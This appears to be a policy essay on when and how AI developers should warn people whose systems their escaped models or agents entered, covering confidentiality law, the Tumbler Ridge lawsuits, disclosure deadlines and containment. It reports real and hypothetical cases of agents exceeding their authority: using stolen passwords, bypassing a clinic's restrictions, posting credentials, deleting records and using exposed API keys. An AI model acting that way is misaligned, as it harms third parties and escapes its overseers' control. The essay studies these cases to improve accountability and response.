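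Developers rarely publish their contracts with evaluation partners. A partner's main secret is the test itself, which loses much of its value if models train on it. The law protects such information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. American law lets individuals reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected violation of the law. This immunity does not extend to telling the victim, though in practice a victim has little use for the design of a test.

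Someone can also owe confidentiality without a contract. In *Coco v A. N. Clark* (1969), an English judge set out what a claim for breach of confidence requires. The information must be confidential, the recipient must have received it in circumstances that implied a duty to keep it secret, and the recipient must have used it without permission, to the detriment of the person who shared it. This would probably protect what a user tells an assistant about an illness or a marriage.

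Privacy law also limits disclosure when an operator's records contain personal data. Under the GDPR, the developer is then usually the operator's processor and may handle the data only on the operator's documented instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. A developer that sent a stranger an extract from those records would probably exceed its instructions.

### Three escapes and what each victim needs

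Larkfield was running an internal test when its model posted the dental wholesaler's passwords online, so it has no customer's confidentiality to protect. The wholesaler needs to know which passwords the model posted, where and when, and what else the model did on the wholesaler's systems. It also needs the internet addresses the model connected from, so that it can search its logs for them. It does not need to know the purpose of the test, how the unreleased model scored or who the other victims were. If the addresses belong to an evaluation partner, the partner might regard them as confidential, but they are already in the wholesaler's logs.

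An escape from an operator's product involves more secrets. Suppose an operator called Fennimore sells a bookkeeping agent built on Larkfield's model. While chasing an invoice for a builder, the agent finds a timber merchant's staff password in an old email, logs in to the merchant's ordering system and cancels three other customers' orders. Larkfield's logs contain the builder's accounts and Fennimore's instructions to the agent, which would be useful to a competitor. The merchant needs to know only when the agent logged in, which orders it cancelled and which password to replace. It would also like to know how the agent got the password. Larkfield can explain, without naming the builder, that a member of the merchant's staff had once emailed it to somebody.

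The hardest case involves a user's private life. A man asks an agent to find out whether his biopsy results are ready, and mentions that he hasn't told his wife about the biopsy. The agent gets past the restrictions on a clinic's website and opens the records of forty patients, including his. The clinic needs to know which records the agent opened, when and how it reached them, and where any copies are. It doesn't need to read the conversation or know which of the forty patients was using the agent. Larkfield can list the records alphabetically so that their order doesn't identify him. But if the agent got in through his patient login, the clinic has to know which login to block, so Larkfield should disclose his identity but not the conversation.

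| Where the model escaped from | What the person at risk needs | What the developer can withhold | What is both needed and confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's internal test | The exposed passwords, where and when the model posted them, its other actions, the addresses it used | The test's design, the model's score, other victims' names | Perhaps the partner's addresses |
| Fennimore's bookkeeping agent | The time of the login, the password, the cancelled orders | The builder's accounts, Fennimore's instructions | Perhaps where the agent found the password |
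| A patient's personal agent | The forty records, the time, the agent's route, any copies | The conversation, and usually the patient's name | The patient's login, if the agent used it |

The events of 2026 suggest that warnings seldom need to include customers' confidential information. OpenAI's email to Services Australia about the Medicare portal, for example, contained none. The late warnings of 2026 all seem to have followed tests, training or other runs that developers or their partners had started themselves, so confidentiality owed to customers does not explain the delays. Warnings will probably involve confidential information more often as agents do more work for paying customers, particularly when an agent misuses an account that a customer gave it.

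### Exceptions to confidentiality

In *Tarasoff*, a patient had told his therapist that he meant to kill a young woman. The California Supreme Court wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins". The court limited confidentiality even though it is unusually important in therapy, where patients need to speak freely. An operator's wish to hide its instructions to an agent deserves much less protection. But the danger in *Tarasoff* was murder, so the case gives little guidance when the danger is that somebody will misuse a password.

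English law has a public-interest defence to claims for breach of confidence. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a man who had killed five people was being held in a secure hospital, and his lawyers asked a psychiatrist for a report to support his transfer. The report was unfavourable, so they dropped the application. The psychiatrist believed the man was still dangerous and sent the report to the hospital anyway. The Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so, though one judge added that he could not lawfully have sold it to a newspaper.

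The public interest defence can cover harm that is not physical. In *Initial Services v Putterill* (1968), a former employee had given a newspaper documents that, he said, showed his employer was fixing prices. The Court of Appeal allowed him to argue the defence, and Lord Denning said that the recipient of such information should have a proper interest in receiving it. The owner of a system that an agent has entered plainly has such an interest. Readers of a developer's blog have a much weaker interest in knowing which customer's agent it was. The defence gives a cautious company limited comfort, because a judge decides whether it applies only after the company has disclosed the information.

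The main American statute, the Stored Communications Act, is more rigid. It bars companies that offer communication or remote computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. Section 2702, which FindLaw reproduces, makes an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. The provider may then disclose the contents only to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local body. Larkfield could not use this exception to send the timber merchant a transcript, or to send anyone a transcript about stolen money or data.

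The Act also lets providers give the police the contents of communications that they obtained inadvertently and that appear to relate to a crime. Theft would qualify, but a developer that finds such contents by scanning its logs for break-ins has not obtained them inadvertently. This exception does not permit disclosure to the victim either.

Other parts of section 2702 are more useful to a developer that wants to warn a victim. A provider may give any private party records about a customer, such as a name or the time of a connection, but not the contents of communications. It may not give the same records to a state hospital unless another exception applies, such as an emergency or the customer's consent. The provider may also disclose a communication to its intended recipient. When an agent sends a command to a clinic's server, the clinic is arguably the recipient, so the developer could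 show the clinic that command. This reading is untested, but it would let the developer disclose what the clinic most needs while keeping the user's conversation private.

An internal test should fall outside the Act, because a developer's own staff running a model are not members of the public using a service.

### Warning through the operator or past it

A developer does not breach confidentiality by telling an operator about the operator's own agent. If the people at risk are the operator's customers, the developer should normally ask the operator to warn them. Suppose Fennimore's agent had sent one builder's accounts to another. Fennimore knows both builders and has their telephone numbers, but they may not have heard of Larkfield, the developer, and might mistake its email about leaked accounts for a fraud.

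That reasoning doesn't apply to the timber merchant, who is a stranger to Fennimore too. Larkfield should write to the merchant directly and tell Fennimore at the same time. It can say that an agent running on its model used a particular staff password at 2.10 pm on Tuesday and cancelled three orders. This message names neither Fennimore nor the builder, so Larkfield shouldn't need anyone's permission to send it. If the merchant later wants to sue, it can ask a court to order Larkfield to disclose the names. Contracts like OpenAI's allow disclosure under a court order.

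A developer may also warn an operator's customers directly if the operator refuses to warn them, does not reply, or would take so long that the danger would grow. An operator may have selfish reasons to delay, since it could lose business by warning its customers. Larkfield should therefore ask Fennimore to confirm that it has warned the builders, and say when Larkfield will contact them itself if Fennimore does not reply.

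Developers could avoid most of these disputes by having operators agree in their contracts that the developer may tell the owner of any system what an agent did there. That consent would satisfy the confidentiality clause and probably the Stored Communications Act. Developers should give evaluation partners the same permission, because partners sometimes learn about an escape first, as Irregular did in Google's case.

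### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

American courts are already considering whether an AI company should have broken a user's confidence. On February 10, 2026, in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home, then six people at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 for conversations about gun violence. According to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations.

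The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that the claimants allege an internal safety team recommended telling the police and the company's leaders overruled it. OpenAI closed the user's account, and she opened another. The company says the case did not meet its threshold for contacting the police. According to Newsday, its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not contacted them.

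Van Dort concludes that OpenAI broke no Canadian law, and would have broken no American one, because both countries allow companies to report such emergencies but do not require them to. By November, relatives of the victims, survivors, the school district and the province of British Columbia had brought 41 lawsuits, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The claimants rely on negligence, among other grounds. One of them, a victim's husband, argues that OpenAI had a duty to protect others, as a psychotherapist does.

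OpenAI answered that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true but doesn't settle the matter, because in *Johnson* the California Supreme Court required a warning from a state agency that had only placed a dangerous youth in a foster home. OpenAI also argues that the constitutional right to free speech protects the conversations, and that none of the account's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school. The point about the school is stronger, because Californian courts have usually required an identifiable victim. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wants the cases moved to British Columbia, whose courts it considers better suited to judge questions of local law and policy. The judge is due to hear that request on December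 17.

OpenAI has cited the user's privacy as a reason for not calling the police. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports the province's reply that OpenAI's privacy policy already let it share personal data with the authorities to protect the public, and that it held the user's name, email address and internet addresses. This is a good answer to any claim that confidentiality prevented a report, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had to make one, because the policy left the choice to the company.

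The argument about privacy continued after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. According to British Columbia's attorney general, OpenAI gave the shooter's chat logs to the Canadian police but refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI then asked a U.S. court to keep the logs sealed. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release with narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she dismissed OpenAI's "vague reference" to British Columbia's privacy law and noted that nobody in the province had asserted a privacy interest. A developer that cites other people's privacy as a reason not to disclose information should expect a court to ask whether those people object to the disclosure.

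Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that Corley also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT or to messages from the second account. She was ruling on sealing court records, and OpenAI had the burden of persuading her. The ruling leaves open whether the Act ever covers chatbots, so a careful developer would still plan its warnings as if the Act applied.

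A warning about a model is easier to justify than one about a user. OpenAI's staff had to predict what a person would do from what she had typed, whereas a developer can read in its logs what its model has already done. A mistaken warning about a model might waste an hour of a site owner's time, but a wrong guess about a person may send the police to the home of someone who has broken no law, a danger that Van Dort notes OpenAI itself has raised. The model also has no privacy to protect, and the developer can often leave the user out of the message.

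In one respect, though, the Tumbler Ridge claimants have a stronger case than victims of escapes, because the danger was to people's lives, which the usual exceptions to confidentiality cover. Most escapes have endangered only data and money. If the court decides that OpenAI should have warned someone, victims of escapes can cite the ruling, but they will still have to argue that the duty extends to losses like theirs. If OpenAI wins, the ruling will help developers less than they might hope, because it will concern a customer's plans rather than the acts of the company's own agent.

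### Arguments for strict confidentiality

People tell AI assistants things they would tell few others, and they may stop if they think the company will pass on what they say. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Lange argues that developers owe their long-term users duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour, much as trustees do to those whose property they manage. His reasons are that the developer controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, while users cannot check whether it serves their interests and come to depend on it as they share more. He adds that a developer implicitly undertakes to act for the user by designing an assistant that seems attentive and concerned. If Lange is right, a developer that repeats a user's secrets to a stranger would seem to breach its duty of loyalty.

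Loyalty to a user does not require a developer to hide what its own agent did to somebody else. The duty of candour also gives the developer a reason to tell the user what happened. A man waiting for biopsy results would surely want to know that his agent had broken into his clinic, not least because the clinic might blame him.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy helps explain why a limited warning need not betray the man. As KC and colleagues describe it, privacy depends less on secrecy than on whether information moves in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. The man mentioned his wife so that the agent would be discreet, and telling the clinic about her would violate that expectation. But the clinic could reasonably expect to hear from anyone who knew that an agent had opened forty records in its own system.

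Operators and evaluation partners may also become less candid. If every problem that Fennimore reported to Larkfield led to a letter to a stranger, and perhaps a lawsuit, Fennimore's staff might report fewer problems. This is a real drawback, though developers can reduce it by promising to disclose only what happened on the victim's system. They also learn about many escapes from their own logs rather than from these reports.

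The most serious objection is that a developer has to look for escapes before it can warn anyone about them, and looking can become surveillance. Suppose customers start 10 million agent sessions a day and one in a million involves an escape. An automated scan catches nine of the ten escapes but wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other sessions. Staff would then have to examine about 10,000 innocent people's sessions, including some about a divorce or a diagnosis, to find the nine escapes.

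To limit the intrusion on users, developers should search agents' actions before conversations. A scan can check which systems an agent logged in to and whether its user had an account there, without reading what the user wrote. If this reduced false alarms to 0.001 per cent, staff would have to examine about 100 innocent sessions a day, and could usually clear them from the list of actions alone. Some intrusion would remain, so the company should strictly limit who sees the results and what else it may do with them. Confidentiality is a very weak objection to searching a developer's own tests, because no user is confiding in anyone there.

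### What developers owe the victims

The victims of an escape also have confidential information to protect. When Anthropic published its account of the three intrusions in July, it withheld the names of the organisations and most of the transcripts to protect those affected. It said it would release one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which a model published a malicious package, and that it was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts. Its reason for withholding them is a good one, because they could show which weak passwords had worked and what the models found in a company's database, and the company might still be repairing the flaws.

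Confidentiality is a reason to withhold transcripts from the public, but not from the victims. Each affected organisation should be able to see the part of the record that concerns it, after the developer has removed other people's data. The organisation could then also check the developer's description of the damage, which matters because Anthropic's first public account did not mention the deleted records that the company reported in September.

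Developers also benefit from this secrecy, since transcripts may show their mistakes. Giving an outside reviewer such as METR access to the transcripts is a reasonable compromise. A developer can also publish the dates, the delay and the type of harm without naming anyone, and ask the victims what they want to keep private. Some may prefer to speak for themselves, as Hugging Face did. A developer shouldn't make its help conditional on the victims' silence.

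A victim's wishes may conflict with the safety of its own customers. Suppose the clinic asks Larkfield to tell nobody about the forty records, and Larkfield knows that the clinic hasn't told the patients, though data-breach law may require it to. Larkfield's duty of confidentiality to the clinic can't reasonably include helping it hide a danger from the patients, so Larkfield should report the problem to the data protection authority, which can order the clinic to act. Larkfield would have the patients' addresses only because its agent took them, and using them would be a second intrusion, so it should write to a patient directly only if that patient is in immediate danger.

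### Systems that keep the developer from knowing

A developer could avoid many of these conflicts by keeping no customer records that it can read. It could delete customers' sessions as soon as they end, encrypt them so that only the customer can read them, or let customers run the model on their own machines. But it might then never find out that an agent had escaped.

Online services in the United States must report child sexual abuse material once they have actual knowledge of it, and large ones face fines of up to $850,000 if they don't. But the law does not require them to monitor accounts or look for the material, Van Dort explains. She suggests a similar rule for other serious threats, with experts at a central tipline deciding which reports should go to the police. Under such a rule, a service that could not read its customers' messages would have very little to report.

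One reason to leave out a duty to search is constitutional. If the government forced companies to search private messages, courts might treat the searches as the government's own and require warrants. This concern is much weaker for a developer's records of its own tests, which contain no customer messages.

A rule based on actual knowledge suits a messaging service better than it suits agents, because the service carries what other people write, whereas a developer supplies the agent that acts. Someone who poisons one of ten teapots and deliberately avoids keeping track of which one can't excuse her silence by saying that she doesn't know whom to warn. Likewise, a developer that knows agents sometimes escape should not remove the only means of detecting an escape.

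This principle might be difficult to apply at common law. The rule on constructive knowledge would not help a victim, because even a careful developer could not discover an escape if the logs no longer exist. The victim would instead have to argue that the developer was careless earlier, when it decided not to keep the logs. For an internal test, that argument should be strong, because deleting the logs protects hardly anyone except the developer.

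Customers can have good reasons to insist that a developer keep no records. A hospital, for example, may not want another company to hold its patients' data. A developer can agree to this without evading its duty to warn, provided that someone else can detect an escape. The hospital could log its agents' actions and promise in the contract to warn the owner of any system they enter without permission. The developer could also supply an alarm that runs on the hospital's machines and reports only that an agent has gone somewhere it shouldn't. If a developer sells agents that can use the internet and arranges neither safeguard, nobody is able to warn the people whose systems the agents enter.

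Confidentiality promises can also limit how long developers keep logs. OpenAI's *Business Terms* promise to delete a customer's content within 30 days after the contract ends. Anthropic discovered its April intrusion at least 85 days after it happened, so if it had deleted its test logs after 30 days, the evidence would have been gone long before anyone looked. Developers could delete conversations quickly but keep, for perhaps six months, a list of the systems each agent contacted. That list could still reveal private information, such as a user's visit to a divorce lawyer's website, so staff should open it only when there is some sign of an escape.

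None of these arrangements work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The developer has no logs of what such a model does on other people's machines and usually doesn't know who is running it, so only the person running it can discover an escape and warn others.

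## When to warn, through whom and with what content

Once a developer has found an escape and worked out what it may disclose, it still has to decide when to write, to whom and what to put in the message. An adequate warning passes four tests:

1. It arrives in time for the recipient to prevent or reduce the harm.
2. It reaches someone who can act on it.
3. It contains enough information for that person to act.
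4. It admits what the developer does not yet know.

The last test is easy to overlook. People who receive a list of what a model did tend to assume it is complete. If Anthropic had added one sentence to its July account saying that staff had not yet checked for deletions, the company whose records the model deleted would have had a reason to look at its backups two months earlier.

### A good warning and a bad one

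OpenAI sent one good warning and one bad one, about seven weeks apart. The good one went to Hugging Face on July 20, as soon as OpenAI had linked the incident to its own models, and while it could still say only that they were "probably" responsible. The warning reached people who could act and told them which credentials to replace. This was an easy case, though, because Hugging Face's security team was on alert and would have read anything relevant at once.

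OpenAI clearly sent its email to Services Australia about the Medicare portal too late, and a public mailbox was a poor choice of recipient. A telephone call, or a copy to Australia's cyber security coordinator, might have saved days. The content was better, although the label "vulnerability" was misleading. OpenAI's statement that it had found no evidence of access to patient records is useful only if the reader can tell how hard it had looked, and the offer of supporting evidence partly met that need.

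OpenAI no longer defends the delay. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company should have been "a lot faster", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian Parliament in October.

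### Getting the message to the right person

Most large organisations have an address for reporting security problems. A developer should write to it and also telephone, because the address receives routine tips and staff may not read the message until Monday. Small sites often have no such address, but the company that hosts the site can usually forward a message, as GitHub did for the users whom the agents in the British test had contacted.

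A genuine warning can look like fraud, because the recipient hears from an unknown company that its AI has broken in and that they must change a password immediately. The developer should therefore include no links, ask for no login details, and give a telephone number that the recipient can also find on the developer's website. If nobody answers within a day, the developer should try somebody else.

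Developers also need a way to receive warnings from outsiders. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes a public form for reporting security flaws to the company. Someone who suspects that a developer's agent is filling up their website needs a similar form, and whoever reads the reports must be able to search the agents' logs.

### How long to keep checking

Recipients disagree about how much a developer should find out before warning them. Lehane said some want a deep analysis first, while others want to hear as soon as OpenAI knows anything.

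A hasty warning can do damage. If the developer has misread its logs, a clinic may cancel a day's appointments over an intrusion that never happened. The developer might also send one company's passwords to another with a similar name. But a stolen password still works while the developer checks.

A developer may therefore wait only while another day of checking is worth more than the expected harm from waiting that day. Suppose Larkfield finds signs that an agent copied staff passwords from a chain of opticians. It is 70 per cent sure that the passwords are real, but they may be dummy data from a test. A full warning would lead the chain to close its booking system for a day, at a cost of $20,000. If the passwords are real, there is a 1 per cent chance each day that somebody will use them to do $300,000 of damage, an expected loss of $3,000 a day. If they are dummy data, a day of checking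 has a two-in-three chance of revealing this.

| | First day of checking | Second day of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Chance at the start that the alarm is false | 30% | 12.5% |
| Chance that the day's checking reveals a false alarm | 20% | 8.3% |
| Expected saving from not closing the system needlessly | $4,000 | $1,667 |
| Expected harm from waiting that day | $2,100 | $2,625 |

Larkfield should check for one day and then warn the chain, even though there is still a one-in-eight chance that the warning is wrong. Ongoing investigation becomes a weaker excuse for not warning each day, because staff have less left to correct and the danger is more likely to be real.

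Real developers will seldom have figures like these, but they can ask whether the answer to an open question would change what the recipient does. Larkfield needs to know whose passwords the agent copied but not why, because the chain would replace them either way. Time spent preparing a press statement doesn't count as checking.

### An alert first, then the details

A developer can avoid much of the conflict between speed and accuracy by sending two messages. The first is a bare alert. Larkfield could tell the opticians that one of its agents may have copied certain staff passwords on Tuesday, that it is not yet sure, that they should change those passwords now, and that it will write again by noon on Thursday.

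Changing the passwords costs the chain $500. Checking for a day before sending the alert would save an expected $100 but risk $2,100 of harm, so Larkfield should send it immediately. Any advice to close the booking system can then wait longer. If the new passwords remove 90% of the danger, each further day risks only $200 to $300, so Larkfield can reasonably spend three days checking instead of one.

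It may not need them. An early message often improves accuracy as well as speed. The opticians' staff can probably tell within minutes whether the passwords are theirs, while Larkfield might take days to establish this from its logs.

*The Most Dangerous AI Tool Got Breached*, an article on the software company Infinum's blog, says that every major cybersecurity framework tells companies to notify early and update people later. That is probably too sweeping, but the European code of practice already asks developers to report promptly to officials and then send updates.

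An alert has to include at least one thing the recipient can do. It should also commit the developer to a date for sending the details, because the developer might otherwise lose interest after sending the alert. The developer's lawyers may worry that an early message will look like an admission of something that later proves false. They can avoid most of that risk by stating which facts are provisional.

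### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published its framework for reporting misalignment on September 16, 2026. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes a statement in which OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited until it could combine several cases in one report. It now intends to publish even when it has not fully explained or fixed the behaviour.

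Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. Gulf News reports that safety and alignment staff then assess what happened, what they still do not know, whether it affected anyone outside the company, and whether to publish it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an employee who thinks OpenAI should disclose a case, but is overruled, can take it to senior leadership.

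Each case goes on one of three tracks. Two have targets of six and twelve business days, and the third, for larger investigations, has no fixed date. That track is generally for complex cases that involve third parties, and OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have gone on it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026).

Those rules govern publication, where the slow track makes sense. A victim may need time to repair a flaw before strangers read about it, and may want a say in how OpenAI describes the incident. OpenAI can also issue an initial public notice before it finishes investigating. A slow track for private notice would be a serious mistake, because incidents involving third parties are the ones where somebody may need a warning.

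OpenAI's separate approach to private notice is less precise. Lehane said in October that the company contacts an affected organisation immediately once it is "confident" it has identified an incident, but he did not commit to a deadline. By October 1, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations, according to CNA's *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. Affected organisations decide whether OpenAI names them publicly.

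"Confident" could mean sure that an agent entered somebody's system, or sure of everything the agent did there. The company could be confident of the entry weeks before it understood the rest. Confidence about the entry is enough for a bare alert, and a strong suspicion is often enough too.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European requirements. Under it, staff analyse after a safety incident whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable". OpenAI commits to meeting the legal deadlines for reporting to authorities, but the section on external reporting sets no deadline for telling a victim.

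One of the six cases that OpenAI published with its September framework shows why public reports and notices to the people affected need separate rules. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, a model looking for earnings figures searched for exposed API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and used them without authorisation. Researchers can learn something from a public report on this, but the owners of the keys need to know which ones to replace, whether or not OpenAI publishes anything.

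OpenAI's published reports are to cover what happened, any harm, and how the company discovered the behaviour. The company could usefully add the date it warned each affected party, so that outsiders could check how long each warning took without learning who received it.

The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* disputes OpenAI's point that there is no reporting standard, because the company has signed one, the European code. The criticism is fair for reporting in general, but the code covers reports to officials, so it would not have specified when OpenAI should write to the owner of a wiki.

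### What the rules on software flaws leave out

Developers have more detailed rules for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the private reporting of software flaws. Under OpenAI's outbound policy, a security engineer must review each report before it goes out. OpenAI generally follows the software maker's own reporting procedure, prefers to email the maker's security address, and does not commit to strict publication dates. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, which makers may need longer to fix.

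Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic normally aims to publish details of the more serious flaws after 30 days and of the rest after 45 days, or when a fix comes out if that is sooner. It may allow another 14 days if the maker is progressing. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, it aims for seven days and may allow seven more.

Google and Meta have similar policies. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has long given software makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. Facebook, now Meta, announced in 2020 that it would generally give makers 21 days to respond and 90 days to fix the flaw.

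These policies all assume that the finder did not cause an intrusion. A researcher who notices a flaw in a program is doing its maker a favour, so it seems reasonable to let the researcher choose the timing and to set a deadline for the maker. If the researcher spends a week checking the report, users are in no more danger than before. The researcher also has nothing to explain about what happened inside anyone's systems.

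When a developer's model has broken into someone else's system, the victim needs to know what the model took or changed, and often only the developer can tell them. The developer should be the one held to a deadline, because it knows about the danger and has a reason to delay a warning that would embarrass it.

OpenAI's email to Services Australia looks very much like a report written under its outbound policy. If staff did use that policy's routine for reporting flaws, this would help explain the address and the wording.

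The shorter period for exploited flaws is still worth borrowing for escapes. A flaw that a model has used to get into a company's network has been exploited, so seven days is a more suitable limit for it than 45. The developer should report the flaw to the software's maker and separately warn the company whose network the model entered.

### Casar's questions

Outsiders know little about developers' internal rules. On August 10, 2026, US Representative Casar and 21 colleagues asked Anthropic which protocols determined when staff had to escalate an incident to the company's leaders and report it to affected parties, the police, other developers or governments (Casar, 2026). They also asked whether staff had followed those protocols in the cases disclosed in July.

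Another question was how often, over the past year, a model that Anthropic used internally had acted outside its authorised container, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to a government body, an affected third party or the public. Both numbers matter because warning the victims in three cases out of three is very different from warning them in three out of thirty.

Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar called the reply "insufficient" and wrote that it had not addressed the question about the number of events or fully answered the one about escalation and notice. Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and identified six affected runs across three incidents, according to *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, an analysis by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Casar asked which period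 and models those runs covered and whether Anthropic could now affirm that there were no other incidents, and a week later Anthropic disclosed a fourth.

Casar wrote to OpenAI on the same day with similar complaints. He said OpenAI had not told him how many escapes it had disclosed to anyone, or what had happened to the credentials and data its models had taken. The answer about credentials and data would matter most to the victims, who can't judge their remaining risk without it. Casar asked both companies for full answers by September 15.

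These are a critic's descriptions of the companies' replies. Anthropic and OpenAI may also have good reason to refuse one of his main demands, the public release of their logs, because the logs could expose the victims. But a company can publish an escalation rule, which states who must be told about an escape and within how many hours, without revealing anything about a victim.

### The intelligence agencies' duty to warn

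American intelligence agencies have had a written rule of this kind since 2015. Intelligence Community Directive 191 applies when an agency acquires credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone. The agency must warn the intended victim or the people responsible for protecting them. The victim need not be American. Officials who are unsure whether the information meets the threshold should lean towards warning.

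An agency can waive the duty on limited grounds, including that the victim already knows of the threat, that there is no reasonable way to deliver a warning, or that a warning would unduly endanger the agency's staff, sources or operations. It can also waive the duty if the person is at risk only because they are taking part in an armed conflict, or if it reasonably believes the person is a terrorist or drug trafficker. A senior officer must decide on a waiver, and the agency must record the reasons.

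The threshold is far too high for escaped models, since it would exclude every known incident of 2026. It is high partly because the agencies usually did nothing to create the threat. A developer whose model escapes helped create the threat, so it should have to warn others of much smaller dangers, including the loss of data or money.

The procedure is more useful than the threshold. A developer could adopt the same preference for warning in doubtful cases, a short list of permitted reasons not to warn, and a rule that a named senior person must approve any exception in writing. It could also copy the exceptions for people who already know and people it cannot reach, but it should not copy the one for protecting sources and operations, because a developer can nearly always leave its own secrets out of the message.

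The directive also has a weakness that developers should avoid: outsiders may be unable to check whether an agency followed it. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, two press freedom groups sued for records showing whether American agencies had known of a threat to him and met their duty to warn. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that the agencies could refuse to say whether any such records existed. Intelligence agencies have a stronger case for such secrecy than AI companies do. A developer could let an outside reviewer read its record of exceptions.

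### A fixed deadline for private notice

In October, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, said that his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately. Lehane answered that OpenAI supported rules made through legislation or regulation and was waiting to see whether Singapore would set a timeline.

A fixed deadline is attractive mainly because the company decides how long to wait but suffers little of the harm caused by waiting. If it only has to warn others once it feels confident, nobody outside the company can show that the warning was late. A deadline also helps employees who want to send a warning when their managers or lawyers want to wait another week.

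The usual objection to a fixed deadline is that it can't suit every escape. Three days is much too long if a model has changed the settings on a hospital's drug dispenser, but may be too short if the developer has only an internet address and can't tell whose it is. Companies may also treat the deadline as a target, so a developer that would have written on the first day might wait until the third.

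These problems are manageable if the deadline applies only to the bare alert and is treated as a maximum. Seventy-two hours seems about right. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations in its July cases. Under the same limit, OpenAI would have messaged Services Australia at least 26 days earlier. If a developer can't identify the owner in time, a senior person could approve an extension in writing while staff contact the hosting company. Within the 72 hours, the developer should still send the alert as soon as another day of checking is no longer worthwhile.

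Deciding when the 72 hours should begin is harder. Lehane said OpenAI's review uses AI to flag material for humans to examine. If the period began only when an employee recognised an escape, a company could leave flagged material unread for months. If it began with every automatic flag, staff would spend their time on false alarms. A workable compromise is to give staff a week to examine each serious flag, then 72 hours to send an alert if they find that a model has entered somebody's system.

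A developer searching years of old records (OpenAI had about 50 petabytes to search) may still find dozens of victims in the same week and struggle to write to all of them properly. But a bare alert is short, and most of its wording can be the same for everyone. If there are still too many people to alert at once, the developer should start with those whose stolen passwords still work.

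## Coordinating the containment of an escaped model

Containing an escaped model usually takes several organisations, which often start working together because of a warning. A bare alert lets its recipient start protecting itself but seldom ends the danger. If a model gets into a clinic's systems, for example, its developer can switch it off and read the logs, but can't change the clinic's passwords or delete a file from someone else's server. The clinic can change its passwords but can't see where else the model went.

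| Party | What it usually knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What the model did and which keys it took | Stop the model, share the relevant records |
| Affected party | Which accounts and data are real, what normal activity looks like | Close accounts, repair systems, restore data |
| Host, such as a cloud company | Who rents a machine and what it connects to | Suspend the account, save a copy of the disk |
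| Package registry | When a package appeared and how often people downloaded it | Remove the package, warn its users |
| Credential issuer | When someone last used a key | Cancel the key |
| National cyber agency | Similar reports from elsewhere | Reach organisations that ignore strangers |

The developer's first message should therefore ask for help as well as offer it. For instance, Larkfield could ask the opticians to save their server logs before overwriting them.

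### The steps in order

The developer should first stop the run, even if it isn't sure anything is wrong. Under rules adopted after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI aims for its monitoring system to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. In June, by contrast, the on-call staff looked at an alert and let the test continue. OpenAI is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers an alert.

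Stopping a model can take days because a company may be running many copies. OpenAI began shutting down the test on July 19 and reported by July 23 that it had stopped all work involving that family of models. On July 29 it found and shut down one more version, which had been running with little traffic. A developer that kept an up-to-date list of every running copy could shut them all down much faster.

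Staff should preserve evidence before cleaning up. OpenAI's responders saved the files the agents had stored in an account at another company, and found Hugging Face's credentials among them. Deleting the files would have removed a danger but might also have destroyed the clue that connected the two investigations. Hosts often delete logs after a few weeks, so the developer should ask them early to keep a copy.

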